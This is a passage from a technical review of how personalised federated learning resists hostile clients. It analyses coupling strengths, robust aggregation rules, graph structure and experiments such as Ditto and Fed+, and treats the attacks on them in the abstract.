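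For mean estimation, client i uses (1 − a) times its own average plus a times the rule's output. Let h = n − f be the number of honest clients, Dᵢ the distance of client i's true mean from the average of the honest true means, τ² the variance of those true means, and v′ = v(1 − 1/h). Allouah and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected squared error, which is smallest at

a = v′ / ((1 + κ)v′ + Dᵢ² + κτ²).

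With κ = 0 and an average Dᵢ², this reduces to the formula for honest devices, v/(v + τ²). The harm attackers can do depends on the spread of the honest inputs, because a robust rule can still mistake a hostile value within that spread for an honest one. How far the attackers' values are from the truth does not appear in the formula.

In the ten-device example, the smallest κ that any rule can have is f/(n − 2f) = 1/8. With a rule that achieves this, a typical honest device would choose a = 0.71 whether the lie is 10 or 100. With the squared penalty alone, it would have to choose a = 0.42 for a lie of 10 and a = 0.01 for a lie of 100. The rule can also be used with a penalty. If a server uses it to aggregate the clients' local averages into c, and each client adds α(wᵢ − c)² to its loss, the result is the same estimate with a = 2α/(1 + 2α), so a = 0.71 corresponds to α = 1.2.

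Even if all honest clients have the same true mean, the formula gives a value of a no greater than 1/(1 + κ). Robust aggregation is less precise than an average over only the honest clients, so a client should always give its own data some extra weight.

Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 clients, by default including 100 hostile ones, which reversed the sign of their values. Each client had 20 records with a standard deviation of 15, and the true means varied between clients with a standard deviation of 2. The aggregation rule replaced each input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, then took a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values. With κ = f/(n − 2f), which Allouah and colleagues also used for their predictions, the formula gives a best a of 0.74 without attackers, 0.67 with 50, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. The simulated optima followed very similar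 trends. With 150 attackers, the error at the best a was half that of training alone.

They also varied the task's difficulty, measured by σ²/m, the variance of a client's own estimate from its m records. As the standard deviation σ of the records rises from 1 to 31, the formula's best a rises from about 0.01 to 0.74. In the simulations, the best a also rose with σ but never reached 1.

### When local data make collaboration pointless

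For binary classification, Allouah and colleagues use a resource-intensive algorithm that they chose for analysis rather than for practice. In each round, every client sends its current model to all the others, and each returns the gradient of its own loss at that model. The client combines these gradients robustly, averages the result with its own gradient using weights a and 1 − a respectively, and takes a gradient step.

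The theorem assumes smooth, strongly convex losses with values between 0 and 1. After long training, it bounds how much worse client i's expected loss is than that of the best model for client i. With high probability, the excess is at most

5La²κG²/μ² + 2aΦᵢ + 4β √((1 − a + a/h)²/m + a²/(mh)).

The first term is the damage from attackers. It grows with the variance G² of the honest clients' gradients and depends on the largest and smallest curvature of the losses, L and μ. The middle term is the mismatch between client i's distribution and the honest average, where Φᵢ bounds how much any single model's expected loss can differ between the two. The last term is sampling error. It falls as a grows, and the factor β rises roughly with the square root of the pseudo-dimension P, which measures how flexible the model class is.

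Leaving out constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues find that the bound is smallest at

a ≈ (√(P/m) − Φᵢ) / ((f/n)G²),

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose that P = 10, m = 1,000, Φᵢ = 0.05 and G² = 1. The numerator is 0.05, so a is 0.33 with 15% hostile clients and 0.17 with 30%. With 4,000 records per client the numerator is zero, and the client should train alone even if everyone else is honest. Since the rule omits constants, these values show directions and proportions only.

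As f approaches zero, the rule reduces to sharing either everything or nothing, much like the theorem of the alternative for honest devices. It gives intermediate values only when there are attackers, because the damage they do grows with a² while the other terms in the simplified bound are linear in a. The formula for means gives intermediate values even without attackers, because it uses squared error, in which the bias also grows with a².

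The bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. With L = 1 and μ = 0.01, the factor 5L/μ² is 50,000. Unless κG² is tiny, the first term then exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, for almost any useful value of a. The theorem shows what the best collaboration level depends on, but a designer can't use it to calculate that level.

### Tests with 3, 6 and 9 hostile clients out of 20

Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect phishing and a convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits. Each test had 20 clients, up to 9 of them hostile. They drew a different mixture of classes for each client and tested each client's model on data with the same mixture, so the results measure personal accuracy. The main attack was again sign flipping, and the defence was the same two-step rule as in the simulations.

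With 9 hostile clients, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on the clients' own test data, which is worse than random guessing on the two-class phishing task. Lowering a improved accuracy substantially. With 3 or 6 hostile clients and little local data, an intermediate a gave higher accuracy on MNIST than either extreme. The same happened on the phishing data with 3 hostile clients. The more records each client had, the fewer hostile clients it took for separate training to beat robust federated learning.

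The collapse at 9 attackers fits the mean formula. With 20 clients, κ = f/(n − 2f) is 0.21 for 3 attackers, 0.75 for 6 and 4.5 for 9. The largest sensible a, 1/(1 + κ), therefore falls from 0.82 to 0.57 to 0.18. However, the theorem does not cover the MNIST experiment, because the network's loss is not convex and the task has ten classes.

"Fine-tuned" means that Allouah and colleagues chose the value of a after looking at the test results for each attack. The tests therefore show what a well-chosen value could achieve, but not that a defender would find it. They also don't show how a penalty on the edges of a graph would perform, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to regularisation.

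### Not knowing how many attackers there are

A robust rule usually needs an estimate f̂ of the number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large. A trimmed mean shows why: if it discards the two highest values and three attackers send huge ones, one of them stays in the average. Guessing too high is safer but costs accuracy, because the best possible κ is of order

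f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

With 20 clients and 3 attackers, this is 0.21 for a correct guess and 1.13 for a guess of 9. If κ equals these numbers, the largest sensible value of a drops from 0.82 to 0.47. Their theorems concern a single shared model, but for personal models they imply that a client who is unsure about f should assume a high f̂ and collaborate less.

A client also needs κ for the rule it uses, and the proven values are often much higher than the theoretical minimum. For one attacker among ten, Chen, Zhang and Huang list a proven κ for the trimmed mean that works out at 0.84, compared with a minimum of 0.125. Using this value in the ten-device example would reduce the recommended a from 0.71 to 0.43. The proven value is only an upper bound, so the best a could lie anywhere between 0.43 and 0.71.

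### Choosing what to share

Two co-authors of the fine-tuning paper have since worked on a different approach. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits each model into a shared part that turns raw inputs into useful features and a personal linear head that turns those features into predictions. In each round, a client first fits its head to its own data, then sends the server a gradient for the shared part only. The server combines the clients' gradients robustly.

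Robust aggregation normally leaves an error of order κG² because honest gradients differ. In this scheme, most of the differences between clients are in the heads, which they never send. Toso and colleagues prove that the error caused by attackers is then of order

κσ² (d_rep/(τ_s h) + d_head/τ_s),

where τ_s is the number of records per client in each round, σ² measures label noise, and d_rep and d_head are the numbers of parameters in the shared part and in each head. The other terms shrink as training continues. With enough records per client, the damage disappears even if the clients' models differ greatly.

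The theorem makes three strong assumptions: one shared set of features suits every honest client, κ is below a threshold, and each client fits its head exactly in every round. The shared features play the role of the single true model in Jung's estimation bound. If they exist, nothing makes honest clients differ persistently in what they exchange. Otherwise, some heterogeneity returns to the gradients, and attackers can again disguise malicious updates as ordinary differences between clients.

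For a graph penalty, this would mean using different coupling strengths for different parts of the model. Jung suggests such penalties for personalising neural networks, not as a defence. Parameters would be identical across devices in the layers near the input and could differ more near the output. With a squared penalty and no robust rule, strongly coupling the input layers would give an attacker the most influence over the features that every device uses.

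### Scoring α on a device's own data

A device that doesn't know f, κ or Δ can try several coupling strengths and test the resulting models on records that it kept out of training. This gives a guarantee that does not depend on its neighbours. Let the device keep k records, train with K candidate values of α, including α = 0, and use the model with the lowest average loss on those records. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the chosen model exceeds that of the separately trained model by at most

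2 √(ln(2K/δ) / (2k)).

This holds even if every neighbour is hostile, because α = 0 is always among the candidates. With six candidates and δ = 0.05, the excess is at most 0.33 for 100 held-out records, 0.10 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000. The devices that need their neighbours most have the fewest records for checking them, and an attacker can avoid detection by sending false values whose effect is too small to distinguish from noise in the test.

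The guarantee has two conditions. The held-out records must not influence any message the device sends, or attackers could adapt to them. The device must also keep the exact model it tested. Ordinary cross-validation breaks this second condition because it selects an α and then retrains on all the data. An attacker could behave well in the trial runs to make strong coupling look attractive, then lie in the final run.

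Each device would naturally choose its own αᵢ. The formula of Allouah and colleagues supports this, since a depends on Dᵢ. In the ten-device example with κ = 1/8, a device at the centre of the honest means should use a = 0.86, and one at a distance of 1 should use 0.44. On a graph, device i can use αᵢ in its own training step without coordinating with its neighbours. However, the steps then no longer minimise a common objective, and a device with a low αᵢ still receives errors indirectly through any neighbour that chose a high α.

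On a star, the server must not use these αᵢ as weights. If it minimises Σᵢ αᵢ‖wᵢ − c‖², its model c is the average of the clients' models weighted by αᵢ, so a hostile client can control c by claiming an enormous αᵢ.

Some recent methods adapt collaboration during training instead of testing fixed values. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses gradients in each round to decide which clients should work together, and suggests that this also helps against adversarial clients. An attacker who imitates a client's gradients could still be chosen as a partner. In *Whom to Trust?* (2025), clients exchange predictions on a public dataset, and each client reweighs its own signal against the group's in every round. The method gives more weight to peers that are competent on the relevant kind of example, so under attack it would need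 a measure of competence that malicious clients can't inflate.

### Pooled scores and liars

Methods designed for honest devices average the validation scores of all devices to reduce noise, but this lets hostile devices influence the choice of α. A hostile device can report a terrible score for every weak coupling and a perfect one for the strongest, then exploit the strong coupling it helped select.

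When losses are unbounded, a single false report can decide the outcome. Bounded scores limit the effect of a false report but can still let it change the result. If ten devices report error rates between 0 and 1, one liar can reverse any comparison in which the honest averages differ by less than 11 percentage points. In the six real-data settings where Schnoor and colleagues compared ways of choosing α, the largest gap between any two methods was about 10 points.

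A device with a broken sensor causes the opposite problem, even if it reports its scores truthfully. In the ten-device example with Δ = 10, strong coupling moves this device's model away from its own faulty data, so its validation error rises steeply with a. Including its score in the average lowers the selected a to 0.09, although 0.42 would be best for the honest devices. Their error rises from 0.62 to 0.86 as a result.

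Taking the median of the scores for each α would limit the effect of a few false reports, but attackers could still behave well during the trial runs and so make even the honest devices' scores misleading.

A server with a trusted dataset does not need the vote. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) use such a dataset to separate clients by their losses. Their method needs only an honest server and one honest client, and does not require the number of attackers. They report clearly better results than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under label flipping, sign flipping and added noise. A server could also use trusted data to score values of α, but the α that scores best may be wrong for a device with unusual data.

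## Can the choice of graph contain the damage?

A graph can keep most of the damage close to the attacker if the attacker has few, low-weight edges to honest devices and those devices have informative data of their own. The edges determine which devices an attacker can affect, how many steps away they are, and how strongly a disturbance passes from one device to the next. An attacker cannot affect devices to which it has no path.

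### How influence fades along a path

Put five devices in a row, with edges of weight 1, and let the device at one end send a fixed value in every round. The other four estimate means under a squared penalty, as before. Let mₖ be the shift of the honest device k steps from the attacker for each unit in the attacker's value, so that m₀ = 1. The balance of forces for a device with two neighbours is

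(1 + 4α) mₖ = 2α (mₖ₋₁ + mₖ₊₁),

and for the last device, which has one neighbour, it is (1 + 2α) m₄ = 2α m₃. The table gives the solution for a lie of 100.

| α | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50.3 | 25.7 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 51.0 | 46.4 |
| α → ∞ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

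On a long path, each step multiplies the influence by (1 + 4α − √(1 + 8α))/(4α). This factor is close to 2α when α is small, exactly one half at α = 1, and 0.73 at α = 5. Ten steps therefore reduce the influence to about a thousandth of its original size at α = 1, but only to about 4% at α = 5.

A similar decay holds on any graph and for any losses with strong convexity σ. A device that is not next to the attacker receives only its honest neighbours' messages, so by the one-step bound it moves at most

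q = 2αd / (σ + 2αd)

times as far as the neighbour that moved furthest, where d is the largest degree of any honest device. A device k steps away then moves by at most qᵏ⁻¹ times the bound for direct neighbours. For the row at α = 1, q is 0.8, so the bound is loose, but it shows what the decay depends on. With σ = 0.01, the value in the softmax experiments on total variation, q is 0.9975 and the guarantee hardly improves with distance.

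The attacker's position matters too, with a larger average shift from the middle of the row than from the end. At α = 1, an attacker in the middle moves its two neighbours by 54.5 and the end devices by 36.4, an average of 45.5, compared with 24.9 for an attacker at the end.

Under a distance penalty, an edge can completely block the attacker's influence. Suppose λ = 1, the two honest devices nearest the attacker have data averaging 0, and the two farthest have data averaging 10. Without the attacker, the near pair settles at 0.5 and the far pair at 9.5. The attacker can move the near pair to any value between 0 and 1, but the far pair stays at 9.5 whatever the attacker sends. The edge between the pairs already pulls with its full force λ, so a small move by the near pair does not affect the far pair. If all four honest devices had the same data, however, their models would merge and the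 attacker could move all four by up to 0.25, including the farthest.

### What the cluster bound guarantees

Many graphs consist of tightly linked groups with few edges between them, and it is natural to hope that damage stays within a group. Jung (2024), in *Analysis of Total Variation Minimization for Clustered Federated Learning*, proved a bound for such groups under the squared penalty. Let C be a cluster of devices whose data one parameter vector w̄ fits well, so that their losses at w̄ add up to at most ε. Write λ₂(C) for the connectivity of the cluster's internal edges, ∂C for the total weight of the edges that leave it, and R for an upper limit on the length of any model outside it. The squared distances between the cluster's models and their average then add up to at most

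ε / (α λ₂(C)) + 2 ∂C (‖w̄‖² + R²) / λ₂(C).

So the models in a cluster agree closely when its inner λ₂ is large and the total weight of its boundary edges is small. The proof extends the earlier argument for a whole graph by holding the models outside the cluster fixed. The theorem covers any non-negative losses, and Proposition 6.1 in Jung's book is the version for linear regression, where ε is the sum of the devices' mean squared label errors. Increasing α shrinks only the term with ε, so a large boundary weight harms agreement at every coupling strength.

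Jung notes that R is easy to find if the loss functions restrict the length of the models, but a Byzantine neighbour can ignore this restriction. For example, a complete cluster of five devices with edges of weight 1 has λ₂(C) = 5. If one edge of weight 1 connects the cluster to an outside neighbour, and w̄ and the neighbour's model both have length 1, the boundary term is 0.8. If the neighbour sends a vector of length 100 instead, the term is about 4,000.

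Receivers can restore the assumption by shortening every incoming model to length at most R. The proof depends only on the messages received, so the bound then also holds for fixed Byzantine messages. R must still be large enough for honest models.

A more serious limitation, which Jung points out, is that the theorem does not cover the error of the cluster's average. All the models in a cluster can agree and still be wrong. In the mean example, suppose one device in the complete cluster has an edge of weight A to an attacker that falsely reports 100.

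| α | A | Shift of the device next to the attacker | Shift of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 |

Dividing the boundary edge's weight by ten removes most of the damage. Raising α tenfold brings the damage back, because the attacker's influence depends on the product αA. The models in the last row are the closest to each other, but on average they are further from the truth than those in the first row.

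Clusters contain the damage from outside attackers but not from a hostile member, because each of that member's edges counts as boundary weight. With an edge of weight 1 to each of the five honest devices, a hostile member moves every one of them by 66.7 at α = 1.

### Good connectivity needs high degrees

Jung's book recommends both small node degrees and a λ₂ that stays large after some links fail, but the two are hard to combine. Proposition 7.1 shows that on a graph of n devices, λ₂ can't exceed n/(n − 1) times the degree of any device, so the least connected device limits the whole network's connectivity. If a sixth device joins the complete cluster of five through a single edge of weight 1, λ₂ falls from 5 to 1. In a random graph that links each pair of devices with the same probability, both λ₂ and the typical degree grow roughly in proportion to that probability.

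In the mean example, suppose four honest devices share the same true mean, and each has a sampling variance of 1. Without an attacker, training at α = 1 gives them an average squared error of 0.26 on a complete graph and 0.32 in a row. Lowering α to 0.29 on the complete graph raises its error to 0.32, so the two graphs' exposure can be compared at equal error. An attacker linked to everyone on that complete graph moves all four devices by 37% of its lie. An attacker at the end of the row moves its neighbour by 50%, but the four devices by only 25% on average.

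The row loses this advantage if the attacker sits in the middle. The average shift rises to 45%, and cutting the attacker off leaves two separate pairs, whose error is 0.52 even without an attack. The complete graph behaves the same wherever the attacker is. Whether a sparse graph limits the damage therefore depends on the attacker's position, which the defender usually doesn't know.

Better placement of the edges eases the conflict a little. Six devices with three edges each can form two triangles with matching corners joined, which gives λ₂ = 2. They can also form two groups of three, with every device linked to all the devices in the other group. This gives λ₂ = 3, not far below the limit of 3.6. At α = 1, one attacker with a fixed message moves the others by an average of 52% of its lie in the first graph and 53% in the second. A large λ₂ for a given maximum degree also means that training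 needs fewer rounds, with no more work per round, which is another reason Jung recommends it.

### Honest majorities around each device

Rules that discard suspicious messages, such as the median or trimmed mean, place a different demand on the graph, because they need most of each device's neighbours to be honest. Even in a network of 100 devices with only two attackers, a device with three neighbours receives mostly false messages if both attackers are among them, and neither rule can protect it.

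In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) worked out which graphs let honest devices agree on one number, within the range of their starting values, despite attackers. In each round, a device discards the F highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the F lowest of those below. If either group has fewer than F values, it discards that whole group. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

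The relevant property is network robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of devices, at least one group contains a device with r or more neighbours outside that group. If no honest device has more than F hostile neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust graph is sufficient to contain the damage. In any two such groups, at least one device then has too many outside neighbours to discard all the honest ones, so its value moves. This condition requires both an honest majority around each device and enough links between groups of devices.

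Ordinary connectivity does not guarantee this. Suppose two fully connected groups of five devices are joined by linking each device to one partner in the other group. Every device then has five neighbours, and λ₂ is 2. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, with F = 1 and no attackers, each device discards its partner's value as an outlier in every round, so the groups never agree. The theorem requires 3-robustness, but this graph is only 1-robust.

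For personal models this failure may be the right outcome, since the two groups could have different true models. The theorem also assumes that devices have no data pulling them back during training. With a distance penalty, a device with a strongly convex loss stays within a fixed distance of its own solution even if all its neighbours are hostile. It still needs an honest majority around it to benefit from collaboration, and for protection when its own data are weak.

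### Learning the edges from data

So far the edges were given, but in practice a designer often has to infer them, which lets an attacker influence its own edge weights. In Jung's general recipe, each device gets a vector that represents its data, such as the parameters of a model it trained alone or the gradient of its loss at a point common to all devices. The distance between two vectors measures how different the devices are. The designer then links each device to its nearest neighbours, or chooses weights Aᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 that minimise the sum of Aᵢⱼ times distance while giving every device the same degree. The recipe assumes honest reports, and Jung gives no tests of it under attack. Still, capping each weight at 1 limits how strongly one neighbour can pull on a device at a given distance.

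Noise in the reported models can distort a graph built this way. *Joint Graph Estimation and Signal Restoration for Robust Federated Learning* (Fukuhara, Hara and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the server estimate the graph and repair the models at the same time. The server looks for repaired models that stay close to the received ones and differ little between connected clients. The same objective penalises edge weight between dissimilar models, favours few edges, and includes a logarithmic term that keeps any client from becoming isolated.

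In the experiment, 20 clients whose local data had very uneven class mixtures trained a small convolutional network, and Gaussian noise was added to the transmitted parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on the clients' own test data.

| Method | MNIST, low noise | MNIST, high noise | CIFAR-10, low noise | CIFAR-10, high noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint estimation | 95.2 | 92.7 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
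| Graph and models in alternation | 89.0 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| Best of five existing methods | 93.1 | 92.4 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Plain federated averaging | 90.5 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 74.8 |

The joint method performed best throughout, though by only 0.3 points on MNIST at high noise. Alternating between updating the graph and updating the models did worse than plain averaging with no graph, so a poorly estimated graph can be worse than none. When up to 10% of the parameters went missing at random, accuracy fell by less than 10%.

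All these disturbances were random, and the tests included no attackers. The objective still suggests how much influence an attacker would have. With the models held fixed, the logarithmic term guarantees every client some edge, but the weight of a distant client's edges is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance. Its pull, which is weight times distance, therefore shrinks as it moves away. An attacker would have little influence if its message was far from the honest models, and would get a heavy edge if its message was close to them.

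Edge weights can also come from correlations. Wan and Vlaski (2025), in *Multitask Learning with Learned Task Relationships*, assume that the true models are Gaussian and that the graph Laplacian is the inverse of their covariance matrix, apart from a technicality about the Laplacian's zero eigenvalue. Each device first trains alone, and each model parameter then provides one sample of how the devices vary together. The method estimates the covariance from these samples and inverts it to get the graph, on which the devices then train together. Wan and Vlaski (2026), in *Decentralized Multitask Learning over Learned Task Graphs*, remove the need for a central computer by having each device invert only the covariance of its own neighbourhood and keep the weights of its own edges.

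Their analysis covers honest devices with noisy gradients. One part of the graph error shrinks as the number of parameters per device grows, and another shrinks as the step size of the separate training decreases. In simulations with ten devices and linear regression, the learned graph gave lower error than separate training and came close to the true graph when the step size was small. Even without an attacker, a graph dominated by a hub had the largest estimation error of three graphs with the same average degree. The theory predicts this because errors around a high-degree device are amplified most.

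The 2026 version can give weight only to links that already exist in a known communication network. This safeguard stops a hostile device from gaining new links, however similar its model looks to those of other devices, but the device can still increase the weight of the links it has.

Other methods check whether a neighbour's model is useful. In *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization* (Zhang, Sapra and colleagues, 2021), each client tests the other clients' models on its own validation data. A model's weight is proportional to the reduction in the client's loss divided by the distance between that model and the client's previous one, and it is zero if the loss does not fall. The method is meant for honest clients with different data, but it also excludes attackers whose models do badly on the client's validation data.

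In decentralised training, a device can filter its neighbours' models with a simple similarity test. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each device accepts a neighbour's model only if its distance from the device's own model is below a threshold. The threshold is proportional to the norm of the device's own model and shrinks as training proceeds. The device averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own, so in each round an edge in effect has either zero weight or a fixed positive weight. Unlike the graph-learning methods above, this one was tested against poisoning attacks, and it outperformed earlier decentralised defences. The shrinking threshold suits devices whose models should end up alike, but on a graph of personal models it would also cut off honest neighbours whose models should stay different.

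### What an imitator gains

An attacker can exploit any rule that favours similar models by sending a near-copy of a device's model. Suppose two honest devices have the same true model with p parameters, and each device estimates each parameter with variance v. Because their data differ, their estimated models are about √(2pv) apart, which is about 1.4 for p = 100 and v = 0.01. An attacker that knows a device's current model can send one that differs from it by only 1, in any direction the attacker chooses, and appear to be the device's closest neighbour. With more parameters, the attacker can deviate further and still appear closest.

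A perfect copy exerts no pull, so an imitator has to deviate to do direct harm, although even a perfect copy may take the place of a useful neighbour. If the device tests similarity in every round with a threshold T, the force of a squared penalty on an edge of weight A is at most 2αAT, as with a Huber penalty. But the test compares the message with the device's current model, which moves, so an imitator that always stays a distance T ahead can pull a device with no other neighbours up to 2αAT/σ away from its own solution. With α = A = 1, that is twice the threshold for σ = 1 and 200 times the threshold for σ = 0.01.

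A graph that devices learn once and then keep is more exposed to attack. An attacker can behave honestly until the weights are fixed and then send false parameters, and a squared penalty puts no limit on its effect. Computing the weights from the inverse covariance makes this worse, because near-copies get very large weights. For two devices whose parameters have unit variance and correlation ρ, the weight of their edge is ρ/(1 − ρ²), which is 0.67 for ρ = 0.5, 4.7 for ρ = 0.9 and 50 for ρ = 0.99. Wan and Vlaski's method projects its estimate onto the set of valid Laplacians, but this doesn't help, because the matrix for a near-copy is already valid. Capping each weight would help, but it would also underuse honest devices that are almost identical.

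Testing models for usefulness blocks pure copying. A copy of a client's previous model doesn't reduce that client's loss, so it gets no weight under the rule of Zhang, Sapra and colleagues. A backdoor still passes the test if the client's data never trigger it.

### When colluders look more alike than honest devices

Attackers that coordinate can make their messages as similar as they like, while honest devices' messages differ because of sampling noise and real heterogeneity. A clustering algorithm may then treat the attackers as the most coherent group in the network. A 2026 study of language-model fine-tuning found that colluding attackers can indeed look more alike than honest devices do. Copied messages defeated Krum in the RSA experiments for much the same reason.

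Attackers can harm learning on a similarity graph even if none of them gets an edge to an honest device. Jung considers a rule that fixes the total number of edges and places them between the most similar pairs. With a budget of 20 edges, five attackers that all send the same model take up ten, because their ten pairs have distance zero. The honest devices are left with the other ten edges and pool less information.

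In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) reduce the weight of clients whose updates are unusually similar to each other, because they expect honest clients to have different data. This works against attackers that push towards a common goal without disguising it, including one attacker with many false identities. But it can also reduce the weight of honest devices with nearly identical data, which are the ones a similarity graph is meant to connect.

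## What happened when personalised training was tested with corrupted clients?

Under moderate attacks, honest clients with personal models did much better than clients that shared one model, and usually better than clients that trained alone. Under the strongest attacks, the advantage over training alone disappeared. Most of the evidence comes from federations with a server, where attackers can affect a client only through the aggregate of all clients' updates.

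### Ditto's objective and its best coupling strength

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, ran the broadest set of tests. In Ditto, ordinary federated averaging trains a shared model w*, and each client k fits a personal model vₖ by minimising

Lₖ(vₖ) + α‖vₖ − w*‖².

The two run side by side. In each round a client computes an update for the shared model and also takes a few steps on its personal model. (The paper writes the penalty with a parameter λ equal to 2α. All settings below are in terms of α.)

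The theory covers the mean example. Of N clients, f are hostile. Their true means vary around the same centre as the honest ones, but with a variance τₐ² larger than τ². With v and τ² as before, the best coupling strength is

α = v / (2[τ² + f(τₐ² − τ²)/(N(N − 1))]).

Without attackers, this is v/(2τ²), as before. With one attacker, it matches the earlier result for a data error of Δ, with τₐ² − τ² in place of Δ². Li and colleagues prove that no estimator is more accurate than theirs at this α, and extend the result to a restricted class of linear regressions.

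The theorem's weak point is that it assumes uncoordinated corruption, in which hostile clients scatter around the honest centre and their errors largely cancel. With 100 clients, half of them hostile, and v = 1, τ² = 0.25 and τₐ² = 25.25, the best α falls only from 2 to 1.33. If the 50 hostile clients instead all shift their data by 5 in the same direction, an error of the same typical size, adding this shift to the formula for honest error gives a best α of about 0.08.

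### Three attacks on five datasets

The experiments used three kinds of corruption: wrong labels, random parameters sent in place of an update, and harmful updates scaled up to dominate the average. The clients were 205 writers of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), 500 holders of clothing images from five classes each (Fashion-MNIST), 515 celebrities with photographs (CelebA), 23 vehicles with sensor data, and 400 users of the question site Stack Overflow. The table gives honest clients' average accuracy, in percent, on their own test data. The attacked columns show results with the largest tested share of clients sending scaled updates, 50% for Fashion-MNIST and Vehicle and 20% for the others.

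| Dataset | Shared, no attack | Alone, no attack | Ditto, no attack | Shared, attacked | Alone, attacked | Ditto, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| CelebA | 91.1 | 69.2 | 91.1 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| Vehicle | 86.6 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 35.0 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| Stack Overflow | 15.5 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 31.1 |

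Ditto's clients avoided the collapse of the shared model, but on all five datasets they did no better than clients that trained alone. They lost the gains from collaboration, which had been more than 20 points on FEMNIST and CelebA.

Mislabelled data did less harm. With half the clients given wrong labels, Ditto still beat separate training by 13.5 points on FEMNIST, 6.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 3.2 on CelebA. It was level with separate training on Stack Overflow and 1.3 points behind on Vehicle.

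Li and colleagues report that Ditto beat the strongest robust method for a shared model by about 6 points on average over all datasets and attacks, but the gap varied widely and sometimes favoured the shared model. On CelebA with 20% of clients sending scaled updates, a shared model built from the median of each coordinate reached 87.0%, against Ditto's 68.9%. On a version of FEMNIST that gave each of 100 clients only five classes, the same median rule reached only 7.9%, even without an attacker. When honest clients are similar, a robust shared model can keep the gains of collaboration that Ditto gives up, but it can fail completely when they differ.

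Ditto can use a robust rule to train its shared model. On FEMNIST, with 10% of clients sending scaled updates, clipping large updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.1% to 81.3%. On CelebA, with 80% of clients sending random parameters, a version of Krum that averages several updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 70.8% to 88.5%.

The comparison also included a method that pulls personal models towards their own average, which is exact GTVMin on a star graph. With half the clients' labels corrupted, it reached 73.2% on FEMNIST and 72.5% on CelebA. Ditto, which keeps the personal models out of the shared one, reached 76.7% and 72.1%, so this separation helped only on FEMNIST.

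### How the best strength moved

Accuracies at fixed values of α show the trade-off more directly, here on the FEMNIST version with five classes per client. The row for separate training varies because each column has a different set of honest clients.

| α | No attack | Random, 20% | Random, 50% | Random, 80% | Scaled, 10% | Scaled, 15% | Scaled, 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
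| 0 (alone) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.005 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| 0.05 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| 0.5 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 42.3 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 |

Among the coupled settings, the best α falls by a factor of ten when the share of clients sending random updates rises from 20% to 80%, and also when the share sending scaled updates rises from 10% to 15%. In the last two columns, separate training beats every coupled setting. Without an attack, α = 0.005 and α = 0.05 are almost equally accurate, so choosing the weaker coupling in advance would have sacrificed very little accuracy here.

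Using weaker coupling as a precaution lost more accuracy on CelebA when 20% of clients had wrong labels, with 71.6% at α = 0.05 compared with 82.0% at α = 0.5. The two settings were nearly level when 50% of clients had wrong labels, and at 80% the weaker coupling was more accurate, with 72.4% compared with 67.5%.

Each client used its validation data to choose its own α from a few candidates, which were smaller if the attack was known to be strong. Clients with very few validation records used a fixed value that also depended on the attack's known strength. In most settings, this procedure lost no more than one point against the best common α, and at worst it lost 4.3 points. Clients might do worse without information about the attack's strength.

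With a convex loss, it makes no difference whether the personal model trains alongside the shared one or after the shared one has finished. For neural networks attacked with scaled updates, training both at the same time gave higher accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the personal models benefit from early versions of the shared model, before the attack has fully corrupted it.

### Fed+ is a Huber penalty on a star

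Kundu, Wynter and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, propose a family of methods called Fed+. Each client's model is wₖ = c + θₖ, where c is the server's model and θₖ is a personal part kept small by a penalty Ψ(θₖ). Training allows wₖ to differ slightly from c + θₖ, with a penalty of ½σ‖wₖ − c − θₖ‖².

The family includes a method already described here. If Ψ is σδ times the unsquared length of θₖ, minimising over θₖ leaves exactly the Huber penalty on wₖ − c, with α = σ/2 and threshold T = δ. The server's best c is then close to the geometric median of the clients' models. Each client's pull on c is at most σδ, which is 1.5 at the MNIST test settings (σ = 15, δ = 0.1).

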